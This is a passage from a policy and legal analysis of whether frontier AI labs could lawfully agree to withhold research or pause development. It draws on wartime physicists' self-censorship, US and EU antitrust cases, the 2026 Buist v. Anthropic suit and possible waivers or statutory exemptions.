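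The agreement also began after much of the important science had appeared in print. According to Weart, by the time the committee started work, anyone could read that fission released two or three neutrons and that the rare isotope uranium-235 split most readily. Scientists kept back three important discoveries made in the spring of 1940: that carbon was suitable for a reactor, that a reactor could make plutonium, and, from a British calculation, that a bomb was possible with an amount of uranium-235 that could actually be separated. The late agreement was therefore still useful, because these practical steps remained secret. But it could not hide everything, since groups in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all worked out for themselves that a reactor was possible if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons.

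### What Flerov noticed

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. They reported this in the *Physical Review*, but no American responded in print. In a passage quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin later recalled that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

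Flerov also concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a library and found that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. That April he wrote to Stalin and urged him to start a bomb project. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear research later that year, though Flerov was probably not the main cause, because Soviet spies had already reported on British plans for a bomb.

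TIME reported during the war that American scientific journals had adopted voluntary censorship, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because it had so little to print. The censorship kept measurements and calculations from Soviet readers, but it also showed them that the subject was important enough to conceal.

### What carries over to AI labs

| Condition | Physicists, spring 1939 | American physicists from 1940 | Frontier labs in 2026 |
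|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what to withhold | Results on neutrons from fission | A committee judged individual papers | None for capability research |
| Detecting a breach | Easy for papers, hard for leaked manuscripts | Editors could stop a paper before it appeared | Easy for papers, hard for leaks, and nobody outside the lab screens its papers |
| Cost of a breach | Very little | Wartime disapproval, and later government pressure | Bad publicity, and perhaps exclusion from shared information |
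| Capable outsiders | Joliot's group was decisive | Foreign groups, including German and Soviet ones | Chinese developers, SpaceXAI, start-ups and universities |

AI labs would find it harder to control publication than the committee did. Breit needed the cooperation of a small number of editors, and American physicists had few other ways to reach a wide audience. An AI researcher can post a paper or code online within minutes, so a journal's rejection would not keep it from the public. Labs have internal reviewers, and several labs could agree to send papers they had doubts about to the same outside panel. But a company that had not signed the agreement could publish without the panel's approval.

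AI also has more groups that could publish what others withhold, as Joliot did. Only two groups in the world were doing the crucial neutron experiment in early 1939, although both believed that many others were. When OpenAI withheld the training method behind o1, DeepSeek and Moonshot both published ways to train similar models within about four months. An agreement is more likely to hold for research that only a few labs can do, for example because it needs enormous computing power, than for an idea that a graduate student could test on a few chips.

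The labs can communicate more easily than the physicists could. Szilard had to reach Joliot by letter and telegram, through a colleague's friend, and the French doubted that he spoke for anyone important. The Frontier Model Forum already gives six companies a private channel, with staff and lawyers who know each other. They could use it to correct misunderstandings like the one that may have helped ruin the 1939 attempt. But the labs still lack a shared view of the danger, which many physicists acquired only when war came. Amodei and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, for instance, disagree about it, and Nvidia sells its chips to companies outside the Forum.

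Labs could also copy the physicists' way of protecting credit. Researchers could give a dated, sealed copy of a withheld paper to a trusted third party, and publish it when the danger had passed or another lab had released the same result. This would reduce the pressure to publish first. It might also make a closed lab more attractive to researchers who worry about their careers, though a withheld paper would do little to help them find a job until it was published.

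Flerov's inference would be harder to make about AI in general, because frontier labs have already stopped publishing most of their capability methods, and a rival would learn very little from one more missing paper. But if several labs had been writing openly about one technique and all stopped in the same month, rivals would probably investigate it. The labs could make the change less obvious by continuing to publish harmless work on the subject. Hiding what their products can do would be much harder. Flerov had no American product to examine in 1942, but anyone could try o1 on the day OpenAI released it.

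## Whether antitrust law allows labs to agree to withhold research

AI labs compete for customers, and an agreement between competitors can lead to an antitrust lawsuit even if its purpose is to prevent a disaster. The physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 had little reason to think about antitrust law because they were not selling anything to the public. US courts have not ruled on an agreement among AI labs to withhold research, but they have ruled on dentists who jointly withheld X-rays, newspapers that shared stories only with each other, and engineers who defended a restriction on competition as a safety measure. Judging by these cases, the legal risk of withholding research together depends largely on what the labs withhold and who needs it.

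### How Section 1 works

The main US law on agreements between companies is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little. For example, a baker who promises all of Tuesday's bread to one café can't sell it to another. Courts therefore apply Section 1 only to unreasonable restraints.

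Anyone who sues under Section 1 must prove an agreement between at least two independent parties. The agreement can be unwritten, as long as the parties reached a common understanding. Section 1 therefore does not apply to a lab that decides on its own to stop publishing, even if that decision hurts its rivals. Section 2 of the Act can apply to a single company that improperly gains or keeps a monopoly, but US law rarely requires a company to share its discoveries with competitors.

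Competitors often behave alike without any agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued four large regional phone companies, claiming that they had agreed not to compete because they had all stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have stayed out for its own reasons. A complaint needs facts that make an agreement plausible, such as a meeting between the companies or conduct that would have been foolish for a company acting alone.

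The *Twombly* rule protects much of the secrecy at frontier labs. A lab can profit by hiding a new training method whatever its rivals do, so if five labs stop describing their methods in the same year, a judge can easily explain this without an agreement. If the five labs instead made the same discovery, met privately, and then each held back its paper for exactly nine months, the meeting and the identical delays would be fairly good evidence that they had an understanding. A lab acting alone would normally worry that another would publish first and take the credit.

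Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, the court chooses a test. Some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, nearly always harm customers. Under the per se rule, courts condemn these without considering the reasons for them. Companies that fixed a price cannot defend themselves by showing that it was fair.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

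1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market, for instance by raising prices or reducing quality or innovation.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making possible a product that none of them could offer alone.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Courts sometimes use a shortened version of the rule of reason, called a "quick look", when anyone with a basic knowledge of economics could see that an agreement would hurt customers. The choice of test matters because defendants win most cases under the full rule of reason and have almost no defence under the per se rule.

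The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents or under their own state's antitrust law. Private companies and individuals bring most antitrust suits, and they must show that their loss came from reduced competition. A plaintiff who wins damages receives three times the loss. If a jury found that 10 million subscribers had each overpaid by $2 a month for a year, their loss would be $240 million and the award would be $720 million.

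In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead points out that federal enforcement decisions do not bind the states. Even if the Justice Department chose not to challenge an agreement, a state attorney general or the labs' own customers could still sue.

### The law applied to coordinated pausing

Felstead applied these rules in 2025 to the four versions of coordinated pausing, in which labs stop work on a type of model after one of that type fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The antitrust risk depends mostly on how the labs commit to pausing.

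In the voluntary version, each lab decides for itself under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust concern here because there is no agreement. This holds only if each lab's decision is independent. A lab that privately assured a competitor it would pause if the competitor did would be close to making an agreement.

In the contractual version, labs promise each other that they will stop research, development and the supply of models. Felstead thinks this is considerably riskier, because a court could treat the contract as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it under the per se rule.

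Courts do not always apply the per se rule to restrictions on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down a college sports association's limits on televised football games, but only after applying the rule of reason. It did so because teams cannot hold a competition without agreeing on some restrictions. Labs would struggle to use this argument, since a company can sell an AI model without its competitors' cooperation. They might do better to cite another point in the opinion, that courts may hesitate to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with. No court has judged an agreement that takes effect only when a model fails a safety test.

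In the third version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. Felstead considers this more defensible, particularly if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests that leave it no discretion. But each lab would still promise to pause when a competitor's model failed, so one company's result would reduce another's output.

In the fourth version, a law requires the pause. Felstead concludes that a lab that obeys would not violate antitrust law, because it is not conspiring with anyone.

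A contractual pause is more likely to hold if labs make firm commitments, notify each other of failures, check compliance and punish cheating. But Felstead notes that these provisions would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. An agreement to withhold research has the same problem. Labs could make it harder to prove by leaving it vague, but then they would have less reason to trust each other.

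OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it raises a similar issue. Felstead thinks OpenAI could probably decide on its own to stop competing without breaking Section 1. But helping the other project would presumably require that project's consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement under which one no longer offered a rival product. If OpenAI shared its research only with that project, the agreement could also disadvantage other labs.

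Felstead expects most forms of safety cooperation, such as testing each other's models or sharing reports of incidents, to survive a legal challenge. Investigations are expensive, and agencies do not open them merely because competitors work together. But labs may avoid useful cooperation if the law is uncertain. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests this uncertainty may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only public models when they tested each other's systems in 2025.

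### Why an agreement not to publish might be lawful

Coordinated pausing includes a ban on publishing related research, but Felstead's analysis concentrates on the pause itself. A ban on publishing alone is easier to defend, because labs sell access to their models but give their papers away. If five labs agreed not to publish their training methods, each could still build better models, cut its prices and take customers from the other four. A plaintiff who called this an output restriction would have to identify a product the labs were selling less of.

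A court would therefore probably not apply the per se rule to an agreement that only restricted papers. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff would have to show harm in a real market. That would be very difficult if the labs withheld only instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, because no legitimate company needs those instructions to compete.

Labs might also argue that secrecy encourages research. A company has more reason to spend $100 million developing a method if its rivals cannot read about it the next month. But this argument better supports a lab withholding research alone, since it can keep its own methods secret without any promises from its rivals.

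Labs could more easily defend an agreement that supports other useful work. Suppose two labs test each other's models and find a way around both labs' safeguards. They agree not to disclose it for 90 days while they fix it. Without that promise, neither lab could safely let the other test its models. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. A short delay that ends when the flaw is fixed would be fairly easy to justify.

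Frontier labs already withhold most of their capability methods. If each lab would have kept a method secret anyway, an agreement to do so harms nobody, but it would not prevent much danger either. An agreement does most for safety when it stops a lab from publishing something it would otherwise have published, and in that case outsiders also have a loss to complain about.

### What outsiders could lose

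An agreement to withhold research could reduce competition in the market for paid AI products, even though the papers themselves are free. Start-ups, smaller labs and universities use published methods to build their own models. If the leading labs jointly withhold those methods, their smaller competitors lose research they need, and customers may eventually have fewer or worse models to choose from.

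The harm depends on whether the labs also withhold research from each other. In the earlier examples, a lab makes 1 unit of progress a month from its own work and 0.4 from each other lab whose research it can read. The table applies these numbers to five leading labs and a start-up that publishes nothing.

| Arrangement | Each leading lab's monthly progress | Start-up's monthly progress |
|---|---:|---:|
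| All five labs publish | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| The five labs withhold from everyone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The five labs share only with each other | 2.6 | 1.0 |

If the labs withhold research from everyone, all six companies improve their models more slowly, and a customer could say the agreement made every product worse. If the labs share research only with each other, they lose nothing, but the start-up falls behind each of them by 1.6 units a month. A closed sharing group for capability methods would therefore give its members a large advantage over outsiders.

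The Supreme Court dealt with a similar arrangement in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). Newspapers in the Associated Press (AP) shared their news with each other, but the association's rules barred them from selling it to other papers. A member could also make it much harder for a local competitor to join. The Court held that these restrictions violated the Sherman Act, even though papers outside the AP could gather news themselves or buy it from other agencies.

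In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court was more lenient towards a group of office-supply shops that bought goods together and expelled one member. It held that the per se rule would not apply unless the group had market power or exclusive access to something that competitors needed. Under this test, a group of small start-ups could probably share research among themselves and withhold it from outsiders. A group containing most of the world's leading labs would find this harder to justify, especially if outsiders could not rediscover the methods within a few months.

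The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is less exclusive than the Associated Press's was, because members may use what they receive only for safety and security and may publish their own findings. The Forum would face much more antitrust risk if members exchanged training methods and promised not to share them with anyone else.

ProMarket, a competition policy publication at the University of Chicago, has warned that another alliance risks violating Section 1. The alliance's members planned to share sensitive information and best practices to protect software on which the internet depends. ProMarket objects partly because the companies would be exercising a public responsibility without government oversight. That makes the arrangement less accountable, but it is not in itself an antitrust violation. A plaintiff would still have to show harm to competition.

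Sharing information can break antitrust law even without an agreement to fix prices. The Justice Department has taken this position under several administrations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), and has argued that even exchanges of aggregated data can be illegal. A lab that described a dangerous capability to a competitor would therefore need to leave out unrelated commercial details. Felstead gives planned release dates and prices as examples of information that could reduce competition between labs. Letting a competitor test an unreleased model is harder to make legally safe, because the tester may be able to guess what the lab will soon sell.

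Researchers choose between labs partly by how freely they can publish, as Bostrom argued, and they would lose that choice if the leading labs all agreed to the same restrictions. Antitrust law protects competition for workers as well as for customers. In 2010 the Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Apple and Google, over agreements not to recruit each other's employees. The companies settled, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a suit by the employees. An agreement not to publish restrains competition for workers less directly than an agreement not to recruit, so a court would probably use the rule of reason, but researchers might be among the most plausible plaintiffs.

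A secret agreement to withhold research would be less likely to lead to a lawsuit, because outsiders would first have to learn that it existed. But labs could hardly use a secret agreement to build public trust.

### Carmakers and pollution-control research

The Justice Department has challenged an alleged agreement to limit publicity about research. In January 1969 it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since at least 1953 not to compete in developing or installing equipment to reduce air pollution from cars. The companies had allegedly shared patents without charge, restricted publicity about their research, and waited for agreed dates to install new devices.

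One such device returned unburned gases from the crankcase to the engine. According to the complaint, the carmakers could have installed it nationwide on 1962 models, and some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963 outside California.

The case ended without trial that October in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The companies admitted nothing. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution-control devices or to restrict publicity about research on the devices. It also barred them from exchanging confidential technical information about the devices and required them to license existing patents without royalties.

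This case weakens the argument that an agreement about research is legally safe as long as companies keep selling their products. The carmakers sold millions of cars throughout the period, but the government alleged that they had stopped competing to make those cars cleaner. Sharing patents was part of the alleged problem, because a carmaker that had to give its rivals any breakthrough had less reason to look for one. A closed sharing group among AI labs could have the same effect.

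The decree is a limited precedent, however. The parties negotiated it, so no judge decided whether restricting publicity would have been illegal by itself. The alleged agreement also delayed equipment that protected the public, whereas labs that withheld instructions for a weapon would be trying to prevent harm. The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement to keep quiet about better safeguards so that no lab had to pay for them.

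Farmers later sought antitrust damages from the carmakers, claiming that smog had harmed their crops, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1973 that they were too far removed from the market in which competition had suffered. Victims of an AI accident might face the same obstacle if they sued labs for agreeing to withhold safety research.

### Dentists who withheld X-rays

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an FTC order to end a joint refusal to provide information. Dental insurers wanted X-rays with patients' claims so they could check whether treatment was necessary, and a group of fewer than 100 Indiana dentists agreed not to send them.

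The Court neither applied the per se rule nor required a detailed study of the market. Patients and their insurers wanted a service that included X-rays, and the dentists had agreed not to compete by offering it. The FTC could win by showing that the dentists had withheld information customers wanted in order to decide whether a treatment was worth paying for, without proving that this had raised the price of dental care.

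The ruling would be a serious problem for labs that agreed to hide test results. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' records wants to know how often the model invents a diagnosis. If four labs found similar error rates and promised each other not to publish them, they would be withholding information that a buyer needs to judge the product. Google DeepMind reportedly held back papers that compared Gemini unfavourably with its competitors. It could do this alone without breaking Section 1, but agreeing with those competitors to do so would be legally risky.

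The dentists' case applies less well to training methods. A hospital can test a model without knowing how its developer arranged the training data. Competing developers are the most interested in reading about training methods, and the dentists' case did not concern competitors who wanted trade secrets.

The Court was later less quick to condemn restrictions on information. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), it considered rules that limited how dentists advertised discounts and the quality of their work. The FTC thought the rules were obviously harmful, but the Court disagreed by five votes to four. It required a closer look because patients find it hard to judge such claims and the rules might have prevented misleading advertising. Labs could make a similar argument for delaying the publication of test results until the test had been properly checked, but they could not easily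 use it to justify suppressing the results permanently.

### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, which barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society said that competition on price would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for customers, and defendants could not use the rule of reason to reopen that decision. The Court declined to make an exception for dangerous goods and services.

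If a lab defended an agreement by saying that competition makes AI dangerous, its argument would be much like the engineers'. The Indiana dentists also made a version of this argument, saying that insurers might misread X-rays and refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court rejected it, citing the engineers' case.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected comments from unnamed antitrust experts on agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. One thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all, and worried that accepting safety as a justification would encourage companies to cite many other social goals too. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

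In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic conduit, so they packed a standards meeting with new members who voted against approving it. They gave safety as their reason, saying that burning plastic might release toxic fumes. A jury found that they had unreasonably restrained trade, and the Supreme Court held that trying to influence a widely used safety code did not make them immune from antitrust liability.

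Felstead thinks a court might still be more sympathetic to AI labs than to the engineers. An AI catastrophe could harm a great many people who never bought a model, while a client who hires a careless engineer had some chance to choose another. But people who later use a bridge the engineer designed had no such choice, so the difference may be mostly one of scale. It is not clear that a judge would feel free to make an exception for that reason.

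The engineers' case matters less for a narrow agreement to withhold research, because defendants need a justification only after the plaintiff has shown that the agreement harms competition. If labs agree to withhold a recipe for a pathogen, they can argue that this has no effect on the market for AI models, and never have to ask a court to weigh safety against competition. A plaintiff can probably show some harm if the labs withhold every new training method, and they would then need to show an offsetting benefit to competition. A claim that the world is safer when AI improves slowly would probably not count.

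### The European car emissions decision

Labs that sell models in Europe must also comply with EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. In July 2021 the European Commission applied this prohibition to Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group.

The companies' engineers had met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can remove more of the harmful nitrogen oxides but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The carmakers agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. They also exchanged sensitive information, so each company knew the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the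 technology to do so.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the agreement. The Commission had never before punished a cartel that concerned only technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It also told the carmakers that some of their other cooperation was acceptable, such as agreeing on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank.

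An agreement to slow gains in AI capability would resemble the carmakers' agreement fairly closely, because each lab would know that its rivals would not offer a much better model. An agreement only to withhold papers would leave the labs free to develop whatever they liked, so the Commission would have to show that it held back other developers or made the labs less eager to innovate. EU law also allows some restrictive agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as they restrict no more than necessary and leave substantial competition.

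American car buyers and dealers also sued the German carmakers, alleging a long-running agreement to limit innovation. Federal courts in California dismissed the case before trial, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in October 2021, three months after the Commission announced its fines. Daimler had given the Commission evidence from inside the cartel, but private plaintiffs in the United States must plead a plausible agreement before they can demand a company's internal documents.

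### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly than they would have under normal competition, so subscribers get less for their money. Stan reports that they want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

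The alleged agreement concerns the pace of development, and the accounts of the complaint do not describe any promise to withhold papers. But the case may show how courts would treat a joint commitment by AI labs. The plaintiffs have tried to prove such a commitment almost entirely from the companies' public statements.

The plaintiffs treat Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer, and the endorsements by Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis as acceptance. They also cite a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint describes the companies' agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint.

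The plaintiffs also say that the coordination began to form before September, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They point to the July statement in which employees of several labs described competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They object to companies replacing individual responsibility with "collective restraint". They accept that each company may slow its own work or ask the government for rules, and they do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

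The companies have several good answers. Agreeing with a competitor about a danger is different from promising to do what he proposes, and none of the three executives committed his company to a particular slowdown. Anthropic's later delay in training would also be weak evidence of an agreement, since a company may decide alone to delay a model.

Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms direct contact between three competitors. But those companies could have spent several weeks discussing how to test models or report accidents without agreeing to slow development. Lehane also did not mention SpaceXAI, and the case against that company seems to depend mainly on Musk's public support for the essay.

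The plaintiffs also sued only six days after Amodei published it. To win damages, they would have to show that their subscriptions were already worth less because of the agreement. It is hard to see how they could measure this so soon, even if the alleged coordination began in July. They can seek an injunction against a threatened loss, but they would still need to prove the agreement.

Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs cite this and Altman's statement that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. But a careful company would also ask about the law before acting, so this evidence can support either side. Some of the other statements, including the July statement, were requests for government action. Since *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally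 protected competitors who jointly ask the government for laws, even laws that would reduce competition.

As of early December 2026, news outlets had not reported a ruling in the case. The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss it under *Twombly*. If the judge refuses, the plaintiffs could demand emails, meeting notes and release plans, which would show much more clearly whether the companies agreed to anything.

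The case gives labs a reason to be careful about announcing an agreement to withhold research. A public promise lets outsiders judge the policy and makes it more awkward for a lab to back out, but it also gives a plaintiff evidence of an agreement, which is the first thing Section 1 requires. Labs could reduce the risk by publishing the exact limits of their agreement, so that a court would not have to guess whether a statement about dangerous papers also covered products.

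### Legal exposure by type of arrangement

The ratings in this table are rough judgments, since courts have not ruled on most of these arrangements. They cover US antitrust law only.

| Arrangement | Antitrust exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One lab withholds research alone | Very low | Section 1 requires an agreement, and a company rarely has to share its discoveries |
| Several labs withhold independently | Low | Parallel conduct is not enough under *Twombly*, but private talks could suggest an agreement |
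| Labs share flaws and threats for safety purposes only | Low to moderate | The rule of reason probably applies; commercial details would increase the risk |
| Labs agree to withhold instructions useful for weapons | Low to moderate | There is an agreement, but little effect on competition |
| Labs contract separately with one outside reviewer, who decides what they all withhold | Moderate | Objective criteria help, but a court may see one joint agreement |
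| Labs agree to withhold all capability research | Moderate to high | Smaller developers lose methods they need, and researchers lose a choice between employers |
| Labs share capability methods only with each other | High | The group may exclude smaller rivals, as in *Associated Press* |
| Labs agree to hide test results from customers | High | Customers need the results to judge the product, as in *Indiana Federation of Dentists* |
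| Labs agree to slow or pause development | Very high | A court could treat this as an output restriction and apply the per se rule |
| A law requires labs to withhold research | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy, though the law itself might violate the First Amendment |

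## Waivers, guidance and other legal protection for coordination

Labs can try to reduce the antitrust risk of an agreement before they sign it. A government agency can tell them that it does not plan to sue, or publish guidance on how it would judge such agreements. Congress can pass an exemption, which takes some activity outside antitrust law or limits what a plaintiff can win. Dario Amodei asked for a "waiver" in September 2026, but no US agency has a general power to waive antitrust law. Even if an agency decides not to sue, customers and state attorneys general still can, and only a statute can stop them.

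### Asking the agencies first

A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department investigates and replies with a business review letter, which it publishes. The letter gives only the department's current intention and applies only to the conduct the company described. The department has said that it never brought a criminal case against a company that had fully disclosed its plans in this way.

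The Justice Department has no fixed deadline for reviewing a proposal and often takes months. In September 2014 the IEEE, an engineering standards body, asked about new rules on patents, and it received a favourable letter four months later. In 2020 the department wrote again to say that people had misread the letter and that parts of it were out of date. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the department and the FTC promised much faster answers, within a week, to questions about public health projects.

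The FTC's version is an advisory opinion. The commissioners may answer questions that are new or of wide public interest. Their staff can also answer, but staff advice does not bind the commissioners.

Labs could use either procedure for an agreement to withhold research. In 2014 the Justice Department said it would not challenge a platform on which companies planned to exchange information about cyberattacks, so it has already approved something close to the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. A promise to withhold instructions for making a pathogen would be new, but the labs could argue that it would not affect any product they sell. They would find it much harder to get approval for withholding all their training methods.

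Labs would need approval for a general procedure before any of them had a result to withhold, because asking about each paper separately could take too long. DeepSeek published its way of training a reasoning model 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the IEEE waited about that long for its letter.

### The guidelines withdrawn in 2024

From 2000, companies could also consult the two agencies' guidelines on collaboration among competitors. These described "safety zones", in which the agencies would not normally challenge an agreement. One covered competitors that together had no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent groups could do similar work. An agreement among most of the leading labs would probably have been too large for either zone, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse agreements outside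 the zones.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead reports that they did so because the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against withdrawal. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect safety cooperation among AI labs. The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement, and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November.

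New guidelines could help labs by stating that a promise to withhold a dangerous paper is not, by itself, a restriction on output. Labs could then rely on the rule of reason with more confidence. But guidelines do not bind courts, and the agencies could withdraw them again.

### Laws that already limit liability

**The National Cooperative Research and Production Act** dates from 1984 and does not expire. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. The members do not need anyone's approval, but if they notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss. In the earlier example of 10 million overcharged subscribers, this would cut the award from $720 million to about $240 million plus interest and costs. The same limits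 apply to suits under state antitrust law.

Felstead thinks that well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the Act covers joint experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. However, the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict the sharing of inventions and developments from outside the joint venture, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to stop someone misusing the venture's own information. Under the Act, two labs could therefore probably agree to keep quiet about a way around both their safeguards that they found in a joint test, but they probably could not agree to each withhold their own training methods.

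**The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015** lets companies exchange signs of a cyberattack, and ways to defend against one, without violating antitrust law or needing approval. A company that shares a warning can attach conditions, such as a ban on sharing it further. But the Act protects the exchange of information about threats, so it would not cover a lab's promise to withhold its own research. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act's current wording covers relevant research shared between labs, but would prefer Congress to mention AI expressly.

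Labs also cannot count on this law lasting. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. A further extension, passed in early 2026, ran only until 30 September 2026, so the Act protects later exchanges only if Congress has renewed it again.

**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 offers broader protection. Its section 708, which covers voluntary agreements between companies, is permanent, though many of the Act's other powers expire unless Congress renews them. The President or a delegated official must first find that conditions may threaten the national defence. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Government officials sponsor the agreement, which can run for up to five years at a time, and monitor how companies carry it out. The companies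 gain a defence against antitrust claims by the federal government, states and private plaintiffs for actions within the agreement.

The government can set up such an agreement in a few months. In May 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting about a proposed agreement on pandemic medical supplies, which took effect that August. Withholding research would be an unusual use of section 708, which the government has mostly used for supplies and shipping. But the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to withhold ways of attacking the power grid might qualify. A general agreement about training methods would be much harder to justify.

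### A new exemption

Congress could write a new exemption for whatever it wanted labs to do. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan July 2026 bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would protect AI labs when they share information about threats. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By September, Congress had not enacted any exemption, according to the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*.

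An exemption for sharing information about threats would not cover an agreement to withhold research. Felstead suggests amending the 1984 Act more broadly, to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. A specific event, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, would have to trigger the restriction, and the process would have to be open, temporary and subject to review. Congress could apply the same conditions to restrictions on publishing.

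Medicine provides a partial precedent. In 2006 Congress allowed drug companies to attend government-run meetings about emergency medicines without antitrust liability, and let the Attorney General exempt agreements that came out of them. Under a similar law for AI, an official would be present whenever labs discussed what to withhold.

| Route | Who decides | Protection | Time needed | Could it cover withholding research? |
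|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | The department says it does not intend to sue | Usually months | Yes, if narrow |
| FTC advisory opinion | FTC commissioners or staff | The FTC is unlikely to sue | No fixed deadline | Yes, if narrow |
| 1984 research Act | Courts, after the members notify the agencies | No per se rule or triple damages | Notice within 90 days of signing | Mainly for results of joint work |
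| 2015 cybersecurity Act | No approval needed | No antitrust liability for exchanging threat information | None, while the law is in force | Mostly no |
| Defense Production Act | The President or a delegate, and the Attorney General | A defence against federal, state and private claims | About three months in 2020 | Possibly, for national defence |
| New statute | Congress | Whatever Congress chooses | Unpredictable | Yes, if the text covers it |

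### The request for a waiver

Amodei's essay of 12 September set out a plan to slow development, which included a request for a waiver. He wanted competitors to be able to hold certain safety conversations without the talks themselves creating a legal problem. Governments would have to permit the talks but would not need to take part, he wrote, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

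Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The two positions can be reconciled, because a lab can slow its own work without an exemption and needs one only to slow down jointly with other labs.

Federal officials were mostly unsympathetic. On 15 September, Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked Washington for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions so that they could agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His doubts carry some weight because he is not hostile to all guidance for competitors, having opposed the withdrawal of the collaboration guidelines. But a company could sincerely prefer a law that bound everyone and still want permission to cooperate until Congress passed one.

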